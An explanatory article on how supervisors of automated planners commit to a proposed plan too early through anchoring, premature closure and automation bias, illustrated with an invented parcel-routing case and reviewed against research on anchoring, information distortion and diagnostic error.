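# Committing to a plan too early: anchoring and premature closure when people supervise automated planners

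## What does it mean to commit to an automated plan too early?

An automated planner is software that proposes a sequence of actions towards a goal. Examples include flight-route optimisers and coding agents that list code changes before making them. The supervisor is the person who must accept, change or reject the proposal.

In an invented example, a dispatcher at a parcel depot has to send out a van with 31 deliveries. At 7:40, the routing software recommends a route on screen, with an arrival time for each stop and a finish at 14:10. The route crosses a canal bridge that the city closed overnight, but the software last loaded its road-closure data a day ago. The route screen doesn't show the data's date, which is two clicks away in a settings panel. The city's own closure map is also publicly available online. The dispatcher can accept the route and send it to the driver, change it (for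 example, by moving the stops beyond the bridge to the end), or reject it and plan by hand.

Early commitment means settling on the recommended plan too soon, even if the plan turns out fine. On most mornings it will, because most roads that were open yesterday are open today, so a dispatcher can accept the plan after a glance without a bad result. Early commitment can happen in two ways. One is a search cut short, in which the dispatcher never opens the settings panel or the city's map. The other is slanted evaluation, in which the dispatcher sees contrary evidence but favors the plan seen first. For example, the dispatcher opens the map, sees the bridge marked as closed, and decides that the map must be wrong because the software would have accounted for a closure.

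### Anchoring, premature closure and automation bias

Anchoring is the influence of the first value or proposal a person sees on their later judgement. The idea goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work in 1974. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists who work with AI advice, stress that the first piece of information can have this influence even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. The 14:10 finish is an anchor for the dispatcher, whose later guess at the finishing time will tend to be closer to 14:10 than a guess made from scratch.

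Researchers who study advice-taking put a number on the pull, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the dispatcher first guesses 15:00, then sees the advised time of 14:10 and settles on 14:25, the estimate has moved 35 of a possible 50 minutes, which gives the advice a weight of 0.7. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula requires an estimate made before the advice. A dispatcher who sees the route first hasn't made one, so researchers have to compare groups of people instead.

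Premature closure is a term from medicine. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023), a list from a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, defines it as accepting a diagnosis before full verification. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on clinical reasoning, describes it as treating a working diagnosis as final and investigating no further. Nobody fully verifies a route with 31 stops, so full verification is too much to ask of a dispatcher. A more usable definition for plans is accepting an answer before examining evidence that could reasonably change it, where "reasonably" depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

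Medical writers also use "anchoring" in a narrower sense. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, distinguishes premature closure, which is diagnosing on incomplete information, from anchoring, which is failing to reconsider when conflicting information appears. The broader sense from judgement research suits planners better, because a first proposal may influence the supervisor even when nothing has yet contradicted it. The two errors often occur together. In a case from MDedge, a medical news site, a busy emergency physician hears that an unconscious patient smells of alcohol and is probably just drunk. The physician notices the smell too, orders no laboratory tests, and misses alcoholic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition. The remark about alcohol is the anchor, and the premature closure is the decision not to order tests.

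Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. In a 1998 study of pilots, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka separates two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, the person follows an automated directive without checking it, or despite contrary signs. The dispatcher who sends the van over the closed bridge arguably makes both errors, by following a bad instruction and by taking the lack of a closure warning as evidence that the road is open.

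Researchers disagree on whether some of these ideas are part of others. Rosbach and colleagues note that some authors count anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists anchoring on the first suggestion as a separate mental shortcut. The three can occur separately. A dispatcher who checks every source but still guesses a finish time too close to 14:10 shows anchoring without premature closure. One who draws up a route by hand and sends it out without checking the closures shows premature closure with no software involved. A dispatcher who plans a sound route, then drops it because the software proposes another, shows automation bias towards a proposal that came second.

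### What the supervisor can see

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, presents the SAT model, which sorts what a display can show about an "agent", meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence. The model follows Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Each SAT level supplies the information about the agent that supports one of these. The following example applies the levels to the van, using invented screen text.

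| Level | What the display shows | On the dispatcher's screen | What the dispatcher still cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | 31 stops in this order, over the canal bridge | Why this order, and when the van will finish |
| 2 | Its reasoning and constraints | Bridge is 12 minutes faster than the ring road; no closures on this route | The age of the closure data |
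| 3 | Its predicted outcomes | An arrival time for each stop; finish at 14:10 | What the forecast rests on |
| Added uncertainty | How far the prediction could be off, and why | Finish between 14:00 and 15:20; closure data 24 hours old | Whether the bridge is open this morning |

The dispatcher in the example sees the proposed actions (level 1) and the predicted outcomes (level 3), but not the reasoning in between. This design is consistent with the model. Chen and colleagues treat the levels as separate aspects of transparency that don't build on one another, and they suggest that under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed actions and the projected outcome.

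Where uncertainty belongs in the model is not entirely settled. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later statement of the model, puts it in level 3, but one of the displays in the same paper adds it as an extra layer on top of the other three. The age of the data is even harder to place. It concerns an input to the reasoning, which suggests level 2, but Chen and colleagues discuss it under level 3, as something that makes a source less reliable. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara (2017) describes a convoy-planning display similar to the one in the van case. The simplest version only recommends a change of path. A fuller version adds the reason, dense fog in the area, and the fullest also gives the time of the fog report.

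Partial transparency means showing the plan and some of its basis while leaving out other information that bears on whether the plan is sound. It can occur even when no SAT level is missing. A designer could fill in all three levels for the van and still leave out the age of the closure data. The level 2 message "no closures on this route" would accurately report what the database held, and it might well reassure the dispatcher more than a bare line on a map would.

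Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to make people's trust match the system's reliability, so a display that reveals a weak system should lower their trust. The problem here is whether a display can do that when it omits the part of the system that is weak.

### The hypothesis as a chain of four links

The hypothesis joins ideas that researchers have mostly studied apart:

1. The plan arrives first, before the supervisor has formed a view of the problem.
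2. The visible reasons make the plan seem sufficiently examined.
3. The supervisor's search stops, or the evaluation tilts towards the plan.
4. A flaw in the hidden part survives into the accepted plan.

Each step in the sequence needs its own evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan always comes first and that each of the three later steps follows from the one before it 70% of the time. The whole sequence then happens in only about 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A solid finding about anchoring, or about how often people follow bad advice, is evidence for only part of the sequence.

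A useful test of whether it matters that the plan comes first compares two groups of dispatchers. One group sees the recommended route before the map, the parcels and the closure list. The other gets the same material but has to sketch a route before seeing the software's version. If the dispatchers who saw the recommendation first end up closer to it, including on mornings when it is a bad route, then order matters. If both groups end up in the same place, the claim that order matters fails. Comparing dispatchers who have a plan with dispatchers who have none would not settle the question, because a decent plan is evidence and moving towards it can be sensible. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI help in safety engineering, gives a reason to expect an effect of order. It argues that an analysis seen first also fixes which kinds of failure seem relevant, which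 makes other kinds harder to think of.

**The visible reasons make the plan seem sufficiently examined.** Without this link, the hypothesis is roughly the same as automation bias. The link is also the hardest to observe because it concerns an impression. One could stop dispatchers just before they decide and ask what the software has checked. The link gains support if those who read "no closures on this route" say more often that the software checked this morning's closures than those who saw only the line on the map. It loses support if the reasons make people more curious, for example about how recent the closure information is. The 2018 paper on the SAT model contains an argument for that opposite result. A planner lists three constraints behind its plan, and an operator who has read other reports knows that one of them no longer matters. Without the list, the operator might never notice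 that the plan could be better. A dispatcher might also stop looking because the phone rings, in which case the visible reasons did not cause the search to end early.

**People can commit to an automated plan too early by not looking for other information, or by discounting what they find.** Skitka distinguishes "short-circuited analysis", in which people act before seeking other information, from the possibility that they notice the information but discount it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call failing to consult contrary evidence weak automation bias, and following the machine after attending to such evidence strong automation bias. Siddique offers a reason why people might stop searching. Checking what is on the screen is a bounded task with visible progress, while looking for what is missing has no obvious end, so people favor checking.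 Siddique estimates that roughly 60 to 70% of effort goes to verification, but this figure is part of a theory and was not measured.

An experimenter can detect a search cut short from a log of which panels the dispatcher opened and how many other routes the dispatcher tried. To detect slanted evaluation, which the log would not reveal, the experimenter can put the closure notice next to the route, so that finding it takes no effort, and see whether the dispatcher still sends the van over the bridge. This test is not conclusive, because a person can look at a notice without taking it in. The claim that seeing the plan first leads to early commitment would be wrong if supervisors who see it first search as widely, and weigh what they find in the same way, as those who do not.

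Acceptance alone is weak evidence that an operator committed to a plan too early. Chen and colleagues distinguish reliance, which they tie to how many sources an operator uses besides the agent, from compliance, which is whether the operator goes along with the plan. A dispatcher who checks the settings panel and the city's map, finds every road open and then accepts the route shows low reliance and high compliance without doing anything wrong.

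The catch rate, the share of flawed plans that a supervisor detects before accepting them, measures whether early commitment lets flaws survive. A lower catch rate for flaws in the hidden part of the plan among supervisors who stopped early or discounted contrary evidence would support this link. If they caught as many flaws as everyone else, early commitment would have little consequence. It is also necessary to measure the share of sound plans that supervisors wrongly reject, because a dispatcher who turned down every route would catch every flaw.

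The supervisor must also have been able to find the flaw. Jovchevski and colleagues count a decision as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible in practice, meaning that a person with the expertise the job requires could have recognised it with proper effort. Evidence that would take unreasonable time to reach does not count. In the van case, the dispatcher could reach the evidence in two clicks. If the city had not yet put the closure on its map and the settings panel had carried no date, a dispatcher who checked everything would still have sent the van to the closed bridge, and the fault would have been in the data.

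## How does a first proposal pull later judgement towards it?

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

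People can also supply the anchor themselves. In another experiment in the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time for only a few multiplications and had to extrapolate from the result. The first few steps give a larger result in descending order, and that group's median estimate was 2,250, against 512 for the ascending group. Both were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

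People in the first experiment were told to move up or down from the number on the wheel, so the results can't show how readily they would have used that number unprompted. A dispatcher gets no such instruction but has to start from some route, and the software's is already on the screen.

### Three explanations and the tests between them

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust away from the starting value and stop too soon. In 2001 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich described this insufficient adjustment as a step-by-step process. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start from 0 °C, the freezing point of water. They test whether that value is plausible, subtract a few degrees if it isn't, and repeat until a value passes. Since a range of values seems plausible, someone who starts above it stops at its upper end. Similarly, a dispatcher who starts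 from the software's estimated finish of 14:10 and knows that vans run late might stop at 14:30, even if anything up to 15:20 is plausible.

If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km higher after the high hints than after the low ones, and a two-minute limit did not significantly increase the gap. The test is weakened because people under the limit worked about twice as fast as the others but did not report feeling more time pressure. In a 2020 price-negotiation study, by contrast, Frech and colleagues asked participants to record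 every step of their adjustment, and the participants moved in one direction by ever smaller steps, much as the theory describes.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. Suppose someone has to say whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres. To answer, they consider whether it could be 800 metres tall, which brings to mind facts that fit a very tall tower. Those facts are still the easiest to recall when the person estimates the height, so the estimate comes out high. A dispatcher who asks whether the van could finish by 14:10 would think of the light traffic and the short stops, and would remember those when forecasting the finish time.

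The third explanation, scale distortion, comes from Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon. On this account, the anchor changes how large other numbers seem, but not how the person imagines the tower. Next to 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so the person picks a larger number for the same imagined tower. Frederick and Mochon found that people's estimates of a giraffe's weight shifted after they had estimated a raccoon's weight, but not after they had estimated a tricycle's. They also found that comparing an anchor with the price of a GPS device shifted later estimates of a camera's price about as much as comparing the anchor with the camera's own price. Selective accessibility does not easily explain that result, since facts about GPS devices are not much help in pricing a camera.

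Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the third explanation by delaying the estimates. In Prague, 512 people saw the names of 13 objects. For each object, they ran a simulated slot machine that produced a number from 1 to 1,000, then said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller than that number. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate. If an anchor distorts the scale only briefly, the later numbers should have removed its effect. Instead, estimates rose by about 234 metres as the anchor went from 1 to 1,000, and the number people had considered immediately before the estimate had little influence.

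Selective accessibility fits this result well, because facts that someone has recalled can stay in mind through a dozen questions. Mussweiler had found that anchors still had an effect after a week. But Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as falsified too, partly because in 2019 Harris and colleagues published failures to replicate one of its key results. More than one process may be at work, and Bahník allows that scale distortion could still explain some cases, such as the giraffe and the raccoon. There is much stronger evidence for the anchoring effect than for any explanation of it.

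### Which anchors hold up

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology and remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the results vary widely, and about 94% of the variation reflects differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular kind of anchor.

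The anchoring effect is weak or absent when a number merely appears in the background and nobody compares it with anything. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reaches the same conclusion, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues did too in a 2020 meta-analysis with new experiments. Anchors from a different dimension, such as a length given before a judgement of weight, also have reduced or null effects.

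Random numbers also tend to produce weaker results, even though the most famous anchor came from a wheel of fortune and Bahník's slot machine produced a clear effect. One possible reason is that part of the usual effect comes from people who treat the number as a hint. The software's 14:10 is on the right scale and about the right van, and the dispatcher has good reason to believe it, so it is among the kinds of anchor with stronger results.

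The evidence on whether financial incentives reduce anchoring is mixed. Across the published studies, anchoring effects are smaller when people are offered incentives, contrary to what Tversky and Kahneman found. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, includes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives did not reduce anchoring but knowledge of the subject did. An experienced dispatcher may therefore be less susceptible than a student guessing the lengths of rivers. However, it would be hard to identify the least susceptible dispatcher. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that measures of how easily a given person is anchored are mostly too unreliable to use.

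### Why the plan seen first need not win

In these experiments people see a number and then answer. A supervisor usually gets information in pieces, some of it after the plan. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which describes how each new piece changes a belief:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, after the k-th piece of evidence, x_k. The anchor is S_{k−1}, the strength of the belief just before that evidence. How strongly the person takes the evidence to count for or against the belief is s(x_k), and R is the reference point they compare the evidence with. When people judge each piece as either support or opposition, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1. In tasks that resemble estimating an average, R is the current belief, S_{k−1}.

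The weight w_k depends on the current strength of the belief, S_{k−1}. For negative evidence, w_k = α × S_{k−1}, and for positive evidence, w_k = β × (1 − S_{k−1}), where α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The same negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

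In this example, which uses invented numbers, a dispatcher starts at 0.5, undecided about whether the route is sound. The software's message "no closures on this route" counts as +0.6, and the city's map with the bridge marked as closed counts as −0.6. The first column of results uses full sensitivity (α and β both 1). In the second, the dispatcher is tired, and sensitivity to the second piece of evidence has dropped to 0.3.

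| Order of evidence | Belief after first piece | After second piece, full sensitivity | After second piece, sensitivity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's message, then city's map | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| City's map, then software's message | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

With full sensitivity, the dispatcher who sees the software's message first ends up doubting the route (0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32), and the one who sees it last ends up trusting it. Psychologists call this a recency effect. With low sensitivity, the first piece has more influence, which is a primacy effect. The model predicts recency when people update after each item in a short series of mixed evidence. It predicts primacy when a long series wears down their attention, or when they make a single judgement at the end of a short, simple series. In that last case, they start from the first item and adjust once for all the rest together.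 If all the evidence points the same way and people judge each piece as support or opposition, order should make no difference.

Experiments support the recency prediction. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence (1993)*, later items had more influence when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the items differed more in value. The effect persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

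Under this model, the first plan does not always prevail. A dispatcher who sees a route presented with confidence and then a red closure notice may well drop the route, perhaps too readily. The model implies that the first plan is most dangerous when the dispatcher never reaches the later evidence or is too tired to give it much weight.

### From a number to a route

A route with 31 stops has no position on a scale, so nobody can say that a dispatcher moved 70% of the way towards it. The numbers within the route can still act as anchors as usual. But anchors have little effect on judgements about a different dimension, so seeing a planned time of 14:10 would not obviously make the dispatcher more likely to believe that the bridge is open.

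Some explanations of anchoring could apply to plans more easily than others. Scale distortion can't apply, because a plan has no scale to distort. Insufficient adjustment would mean that the dispatcher edits the proposed route and stops at the first version that looks workable. Selective accessibility applies most easily, because asking whether a route could be right brings to mind reasons why it would be. Both applications are analogies, and selective accessibility is the theory with the failed replications.

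Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring makes people overestimate the chance that a plan with many steps will succeed. They cited a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red rather than once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed 48% of the time and the single draw 50%. In their account, people start from the 90% and adjust down too little. If each of the van's 31 stops had an independent 98% chance of going smoothly, the whole round would go smoothly only about 53% of the time. This bias would make a dispatcher too optimistic about any long plan, including one drawn up by hand, so it doesn't specifically favour the software's route.

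### How an early leaning changes the reading of new evidence

Research on choosing between options is closer to the supervisor's task. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, asked whether a preference changes how people read new information before they decide. Participants compared two restaurants one attribute at a time and rated how far each attribute favored one or the other. Compared with a control group's ratings, theirs leaned towards whichever restaurant was ahead at the time, a form of slanted evaluation called predecisional distortion. This happened both when the experimenters had given one restaurant a head start and when a preference simply developed along the way. Both effects were larger than the distortion people showed after deciding.

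*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that measured the size of information distortion in 515 students. Some played a mayoral candidate choosing between two light-rail plans, each of which might win or lose votes. Others chose between gambles, song downloads, frequent-flyer offers or medical treatments. They saw five facts in turn, such as the number of votes each plan could win. The first fact strongly favored one option and the fourth strongly favored the other. The experimenters swapped these two at random, so the order varied but everyone eventually saw the same facts. A control group rated the facts under labels that kept changing, which prevented any option from taking the lead.

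On a nine-point scale, the later ratings shifted by an average of 0.41 points towards the option that the first fact had favored, and the shift did not differ significantly between kinds of choice. The odds of choosing an option were about 4.6 times as high when the first fact favored that option as when it favored the rival. For the light-rail plans alone, they were about 2.6 times as high. Across all five kinds of choice, the distorted ratings accounted for a little over half of the first fact's effect on choice, measured in log-odds. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015), a review of the field, reports that the order of information typically moves 20 to 30 percent of participants, or more, from one option to the other. Paying people for accuracy does not remove the distortion.

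In a second experiment, Miller and colleagues kept the earlier facts on view while people rated the new ones. This increased distortion, apparently because it reminded people why they liked the leading option. Planning software usually keeps its plan on view too.

The belief-adjustment example left out distortion. In that example, the closure notice counted as −0.6 whatever the dispatcher already believed. If a leaning towards the route weakened the notice to −0.3, a dispatcher at 0.80 with full sensitivity would end at 0.56 instead of 0.32, and might send the van even though the notice came last.

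A supervisor often has just one plan to accept or refuse. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, studied this kind of choice with 118 students who imagined spending a $150 birthday gift on a handheld organiser. The students read about six features: one attractive (its functions), one unattractive (a price of about $199) and four neutral. Those who read about the functions first rated the neutral features 6.06 out of 9 on average, against 4.86 for those who saw the price first. Both groups read the same descriptions, but 48% of the first group said they would buy the organiser, against 22% of the second. The students could not seek more information or skip any, so a biased search can't explain the difference.

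The same researchers found a similar pattern when 54 students assessed scholarship candidates and formed their own first impressions. Those who had to award or deny the scholarship rated later attributes 6.42 on average after a favorable first impression and 5.10 after an unfavorable one. This evidence is weaker because the experimenters did not control the first impression. A generous marker would tend to give high ratings throughout, even without distortion.

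These people saw a fact, not a recommendation, and formed their own leaning from it. A proposed route might create a stronger leaning because it carries the software's authority, or a weaker one because the dispatcher has no personal stake in it. The effect also depends on how the information is presented. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) got roughly 70% of participants to choose whichever brand they had set up as the early leader. When they instead showed everything about one brand and then everything about the other, the early leader no longer affected the choice. A planner's route also arrives whole, so a dispatcher who compares two complete routes may be fairly safe from this effect, while one who works through a single route detail by detail is closer to the students with the organiser.

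Professional experience helps only in part. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, both groups distorted information substantially, almost as much in decisions from their own work as in other decisions. Auditors distorted it less than salespeople, but holding the auditors accountable, much as a supervisor's review would, did not reduce their distortion. It is uncertain whether the order of information affects physicians' diagnoses. DeKay describes one study in which later information had more influence and another in which order made no difference, although physicians distorted evidence in both. The researchers had asked more questions about the later items, which may have given those items extra weight.

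People can evaluate evidence in favor of the option they lean towards without seeking out evidence that supports it. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) had people decide on purchases, such as whether to buy a digital camera, and let them pick user reviews to read. In three studies, people who were leaning one way did not favor supportive reviews before the choice, and many said they wanted a balance of good and bad. They still evaluated what they read in favor of their leaning. After choosing, they also began to pick supportive reviews.

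Several earlier experiments did find a one-sided search before the choice, but some of them had first asked people for a "preliminary decision", which may have felt like a real one. Chaxel and colleagues avoided this by using a slider with no markings between its ends. A dispatcher who still regards the route as an open question may therefore be willing to open the city's map but interpret it too favourably to the route, while one who has in effect accepted the route may prefer to look at whatever confirms it. The experiments recorded which reviews people picked, not how soon they stopped looking.

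## Why do people stop looking, and when is that a mistake?

Most of the research on stopping too soon concerns medical diagnosis. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that physicians think of possible diagnoses early in a consultation and then gather information to test them. Pelaccia and colleagues found that emergency physicians formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient. Early ideas are often right. Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78% of cases. A supervisor with a newly proposed plan is in much the same position as a physician with an early hypothesis, except that the supervisor didn't come up with the plan.

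People get into trouble when they stop testing too soon. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 cases of diagnostic error by internists (specialists in adult medicine). The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were injured, and 33 of them died. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the physicians where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error. In seven cases they blamed neither the physicians nor the system. In the other 93 they found 548 contributing factors, an average of 5.9 per case.

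System problems, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of the diagnostic errors that Graber and colleagues studied, and problems in the physicians' thinking contributed to 74%. A later paper, *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, reports that only 28% were purely cognitive. The most common single cause was premature closure, which Graber and colleagues defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty knowledge was uncommon. But there were almost six factors per case, so premature closure may not have been enough to cause an error by itself.

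*Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains a classification that separates cognitive errors into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. Premature closure is an error of synthesis, so a physician who has ordered every relevant test can still commit it if they stop asking what else the results could mean. Likewise, a dispatcher could open every panel in the routing software after already settling on a route.

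### Seizing and freezing

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) offers a general explanation of why people settle early. People have a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue, which is stronger in some people than in others and which some situations increase in anyone. This need leads them to "seize" on early information because they want an answer as soon as possible, and then to "freeze", holding on to that answer because they want it to last.

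Any answer can satisfy the need for closure. *Motivated thinking*, a handbook chapter, groups this need with the wish to be accurate, as a motive that doesn't favor any particular conclusion. A dispatcher with a driver waiting at the gate may have no attachment to the canal bridge, and would have seized on the ring road just as quickly if the software had proposed it. Predecisional distortion could set in once the dispatcher leans towards the proposed route.

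People want closure more when further thinking is difficult or unpleasant, for example under time pressure, in a noisy room, during a dull task or at the end of a tiring shift. In 1983, Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found that time pressure made people rely more on first impressions and numerical anchors, while expecting to be evaluated made them rely less on both. Later results are less consistent. The time limit in Röseler and colleagues' river experiment did not significantly increase anchoring, and holding auditors accountable did not reduce their distortion of evidence.

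The medical evidence is mixed too. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, a review, lists heavy workloads, interruptions and fatigue among the conditions that make reasoning errors worse. But the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no effect of interruptions on diagnosis.

Seizing would cut the search short and freezing would bias the evaluation, so the theory could explain both forms of early commitment. But it is hard to confirm from behaviour alone. A tired dispatcher might accept the route because they badly want the matter settled or because they can no longer keep two routes in mind, and the software's log would look the same in both cases.

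### When people keep looking in the wrong place

People can also keep looking and still miss a better answer because the first one directs their attention. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out quantities of water with jugs. After a series of problems that could all be solved with one method, many participants said a similar-looking problem could not be solved, although people who had never learned the method solved it easily.

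Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, looked for the cause by tracking the eye movements of expert chess players. The players were Candidate Masters, about three standard deviations above the average player, and had to find the shortest win in a position that contained two. One was a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know, and the other was a less familiar win in three moves. The players spotted the smothered mate and said they then looked for something shorter, but none found the three-move win. A second group saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible, and everyone in that group found the three-move win.

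In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that players who had seen the smothered mate kept looking back at its squares, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win. Players in the other group divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the right squares shortly before they announced the answer.

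More skill helped, but not enough to remove the effect. In a related experiment, 50% of International Masters, 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters found the shorter win when the familiar one was also available. All of them found it when the familiar one was removed. By comparing these results with those of weaker players, Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution lowered players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. The effect also continued after the familiar solution was removed. Players who had first worked on the position with two wins took 78 seconds to solve the version with one, while comparable players who had not seen the earlier position took 37 seconds.

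An independent study found the same pattern, but mainly when the familiar move was a good one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices up to three minutes to choose the best move in each position. In one position, the familiar move was good but another was better. Eight of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar move, and they kept looking at the part of the board it involved throughout. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

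Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when a familiar move is a blunder, chess players can see that it doesn't work, which may motivate them to search again. A route over a closed bridge is also a blunder, but nothing on the dispatcher's screen shows the problem. The dispatcher is therefore more like a player whose familiar move looks good. This comparison is an inference, since the chess players thought of the first solution themselves and had all the relevant evidence on the board.

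Eye movements also need careful interpretation, because a long look at the first solution can be part of a sensible comparison. The experts who found the best move often glanced back at the familiar region, apparently to work out how their new move would affect the pieces there. Similarly, a dispatcher who keeps looking back at the proposed route may be comparing it with another.

### Premature closure is easier to see after a bad outcome

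Graber and colleagues examined only known diagnostic errors, so their sample can't show how often physicians stop just as early and are right. The reviewers also knew that each diagnosis was wrong when they judged the thinking behind it.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much knowing the outcome matters. They asked 37 physician members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine to read eight descriptions of how a colleague had worked up a case and mark on a list which cognitive biases were present. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, according to PSNet's summary of the study. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

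The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome was good and 3.45 when it was bad. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often after a bad outcome. They also failed to agree on which biases were present. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

This weakens any ranking of causes that relies on reviewers who knew how the case ended, including the finding that premature closure ranks first. It doesn't show that premature closure is imaginary, since reviewers who can interview the physician may do better than readers of a short, ambiguous description. The same caution applies to automated plans. An investigator who knows that the van got stuck at the bridge will notice the two clicks that the dispatcher never made, but nobody reads the log on mornings when the bridge is open.

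Studies can reduce this problem by including cases that went well. In 2012, Zwaan and another group of colleagues published a review of 247 cases, including some that went well. They found faults in the physicians' reasoning in 163 cases but diagnostic errors in only 34, so at least 129 cases with a fault did not end in a diagnostic error. But cases with more faults had more diagnostic errors and more harm to patients.

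In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, researchers watched interns treat simulated emergencies. Anchoring tended to occur with premature closure and was associated with slower diagnoses. The interns still reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions (85%).

### Missing knowledge as a rival explanation

A physician may fail to order a test because they stopped thinking, or because they never learned about the disease it would reveal. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, put knowledge at the centre of diagnostic expertise, whereas many authors trace diagnostic errors to cognitive biases. In the 2012 review, most of the faults were mistakes, meaning that the physicians did what they intended but had chosen the wrong action. That fits missing knowledge at least as well as it fits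 stopping the search early.

There is only weak evidence that slowing down reduces errors, as it should if stopping early were their main cause. Sherbino and colleagues found that physicians spent less time on the cases they diagnosed correctly, but this could be because easy cases take less time. Stronger evidence comes from several experiments in which researchers told some physicians to be thorough and others to be fast, and found no difference in accuracy. Severe time limits did increase errors among novices.

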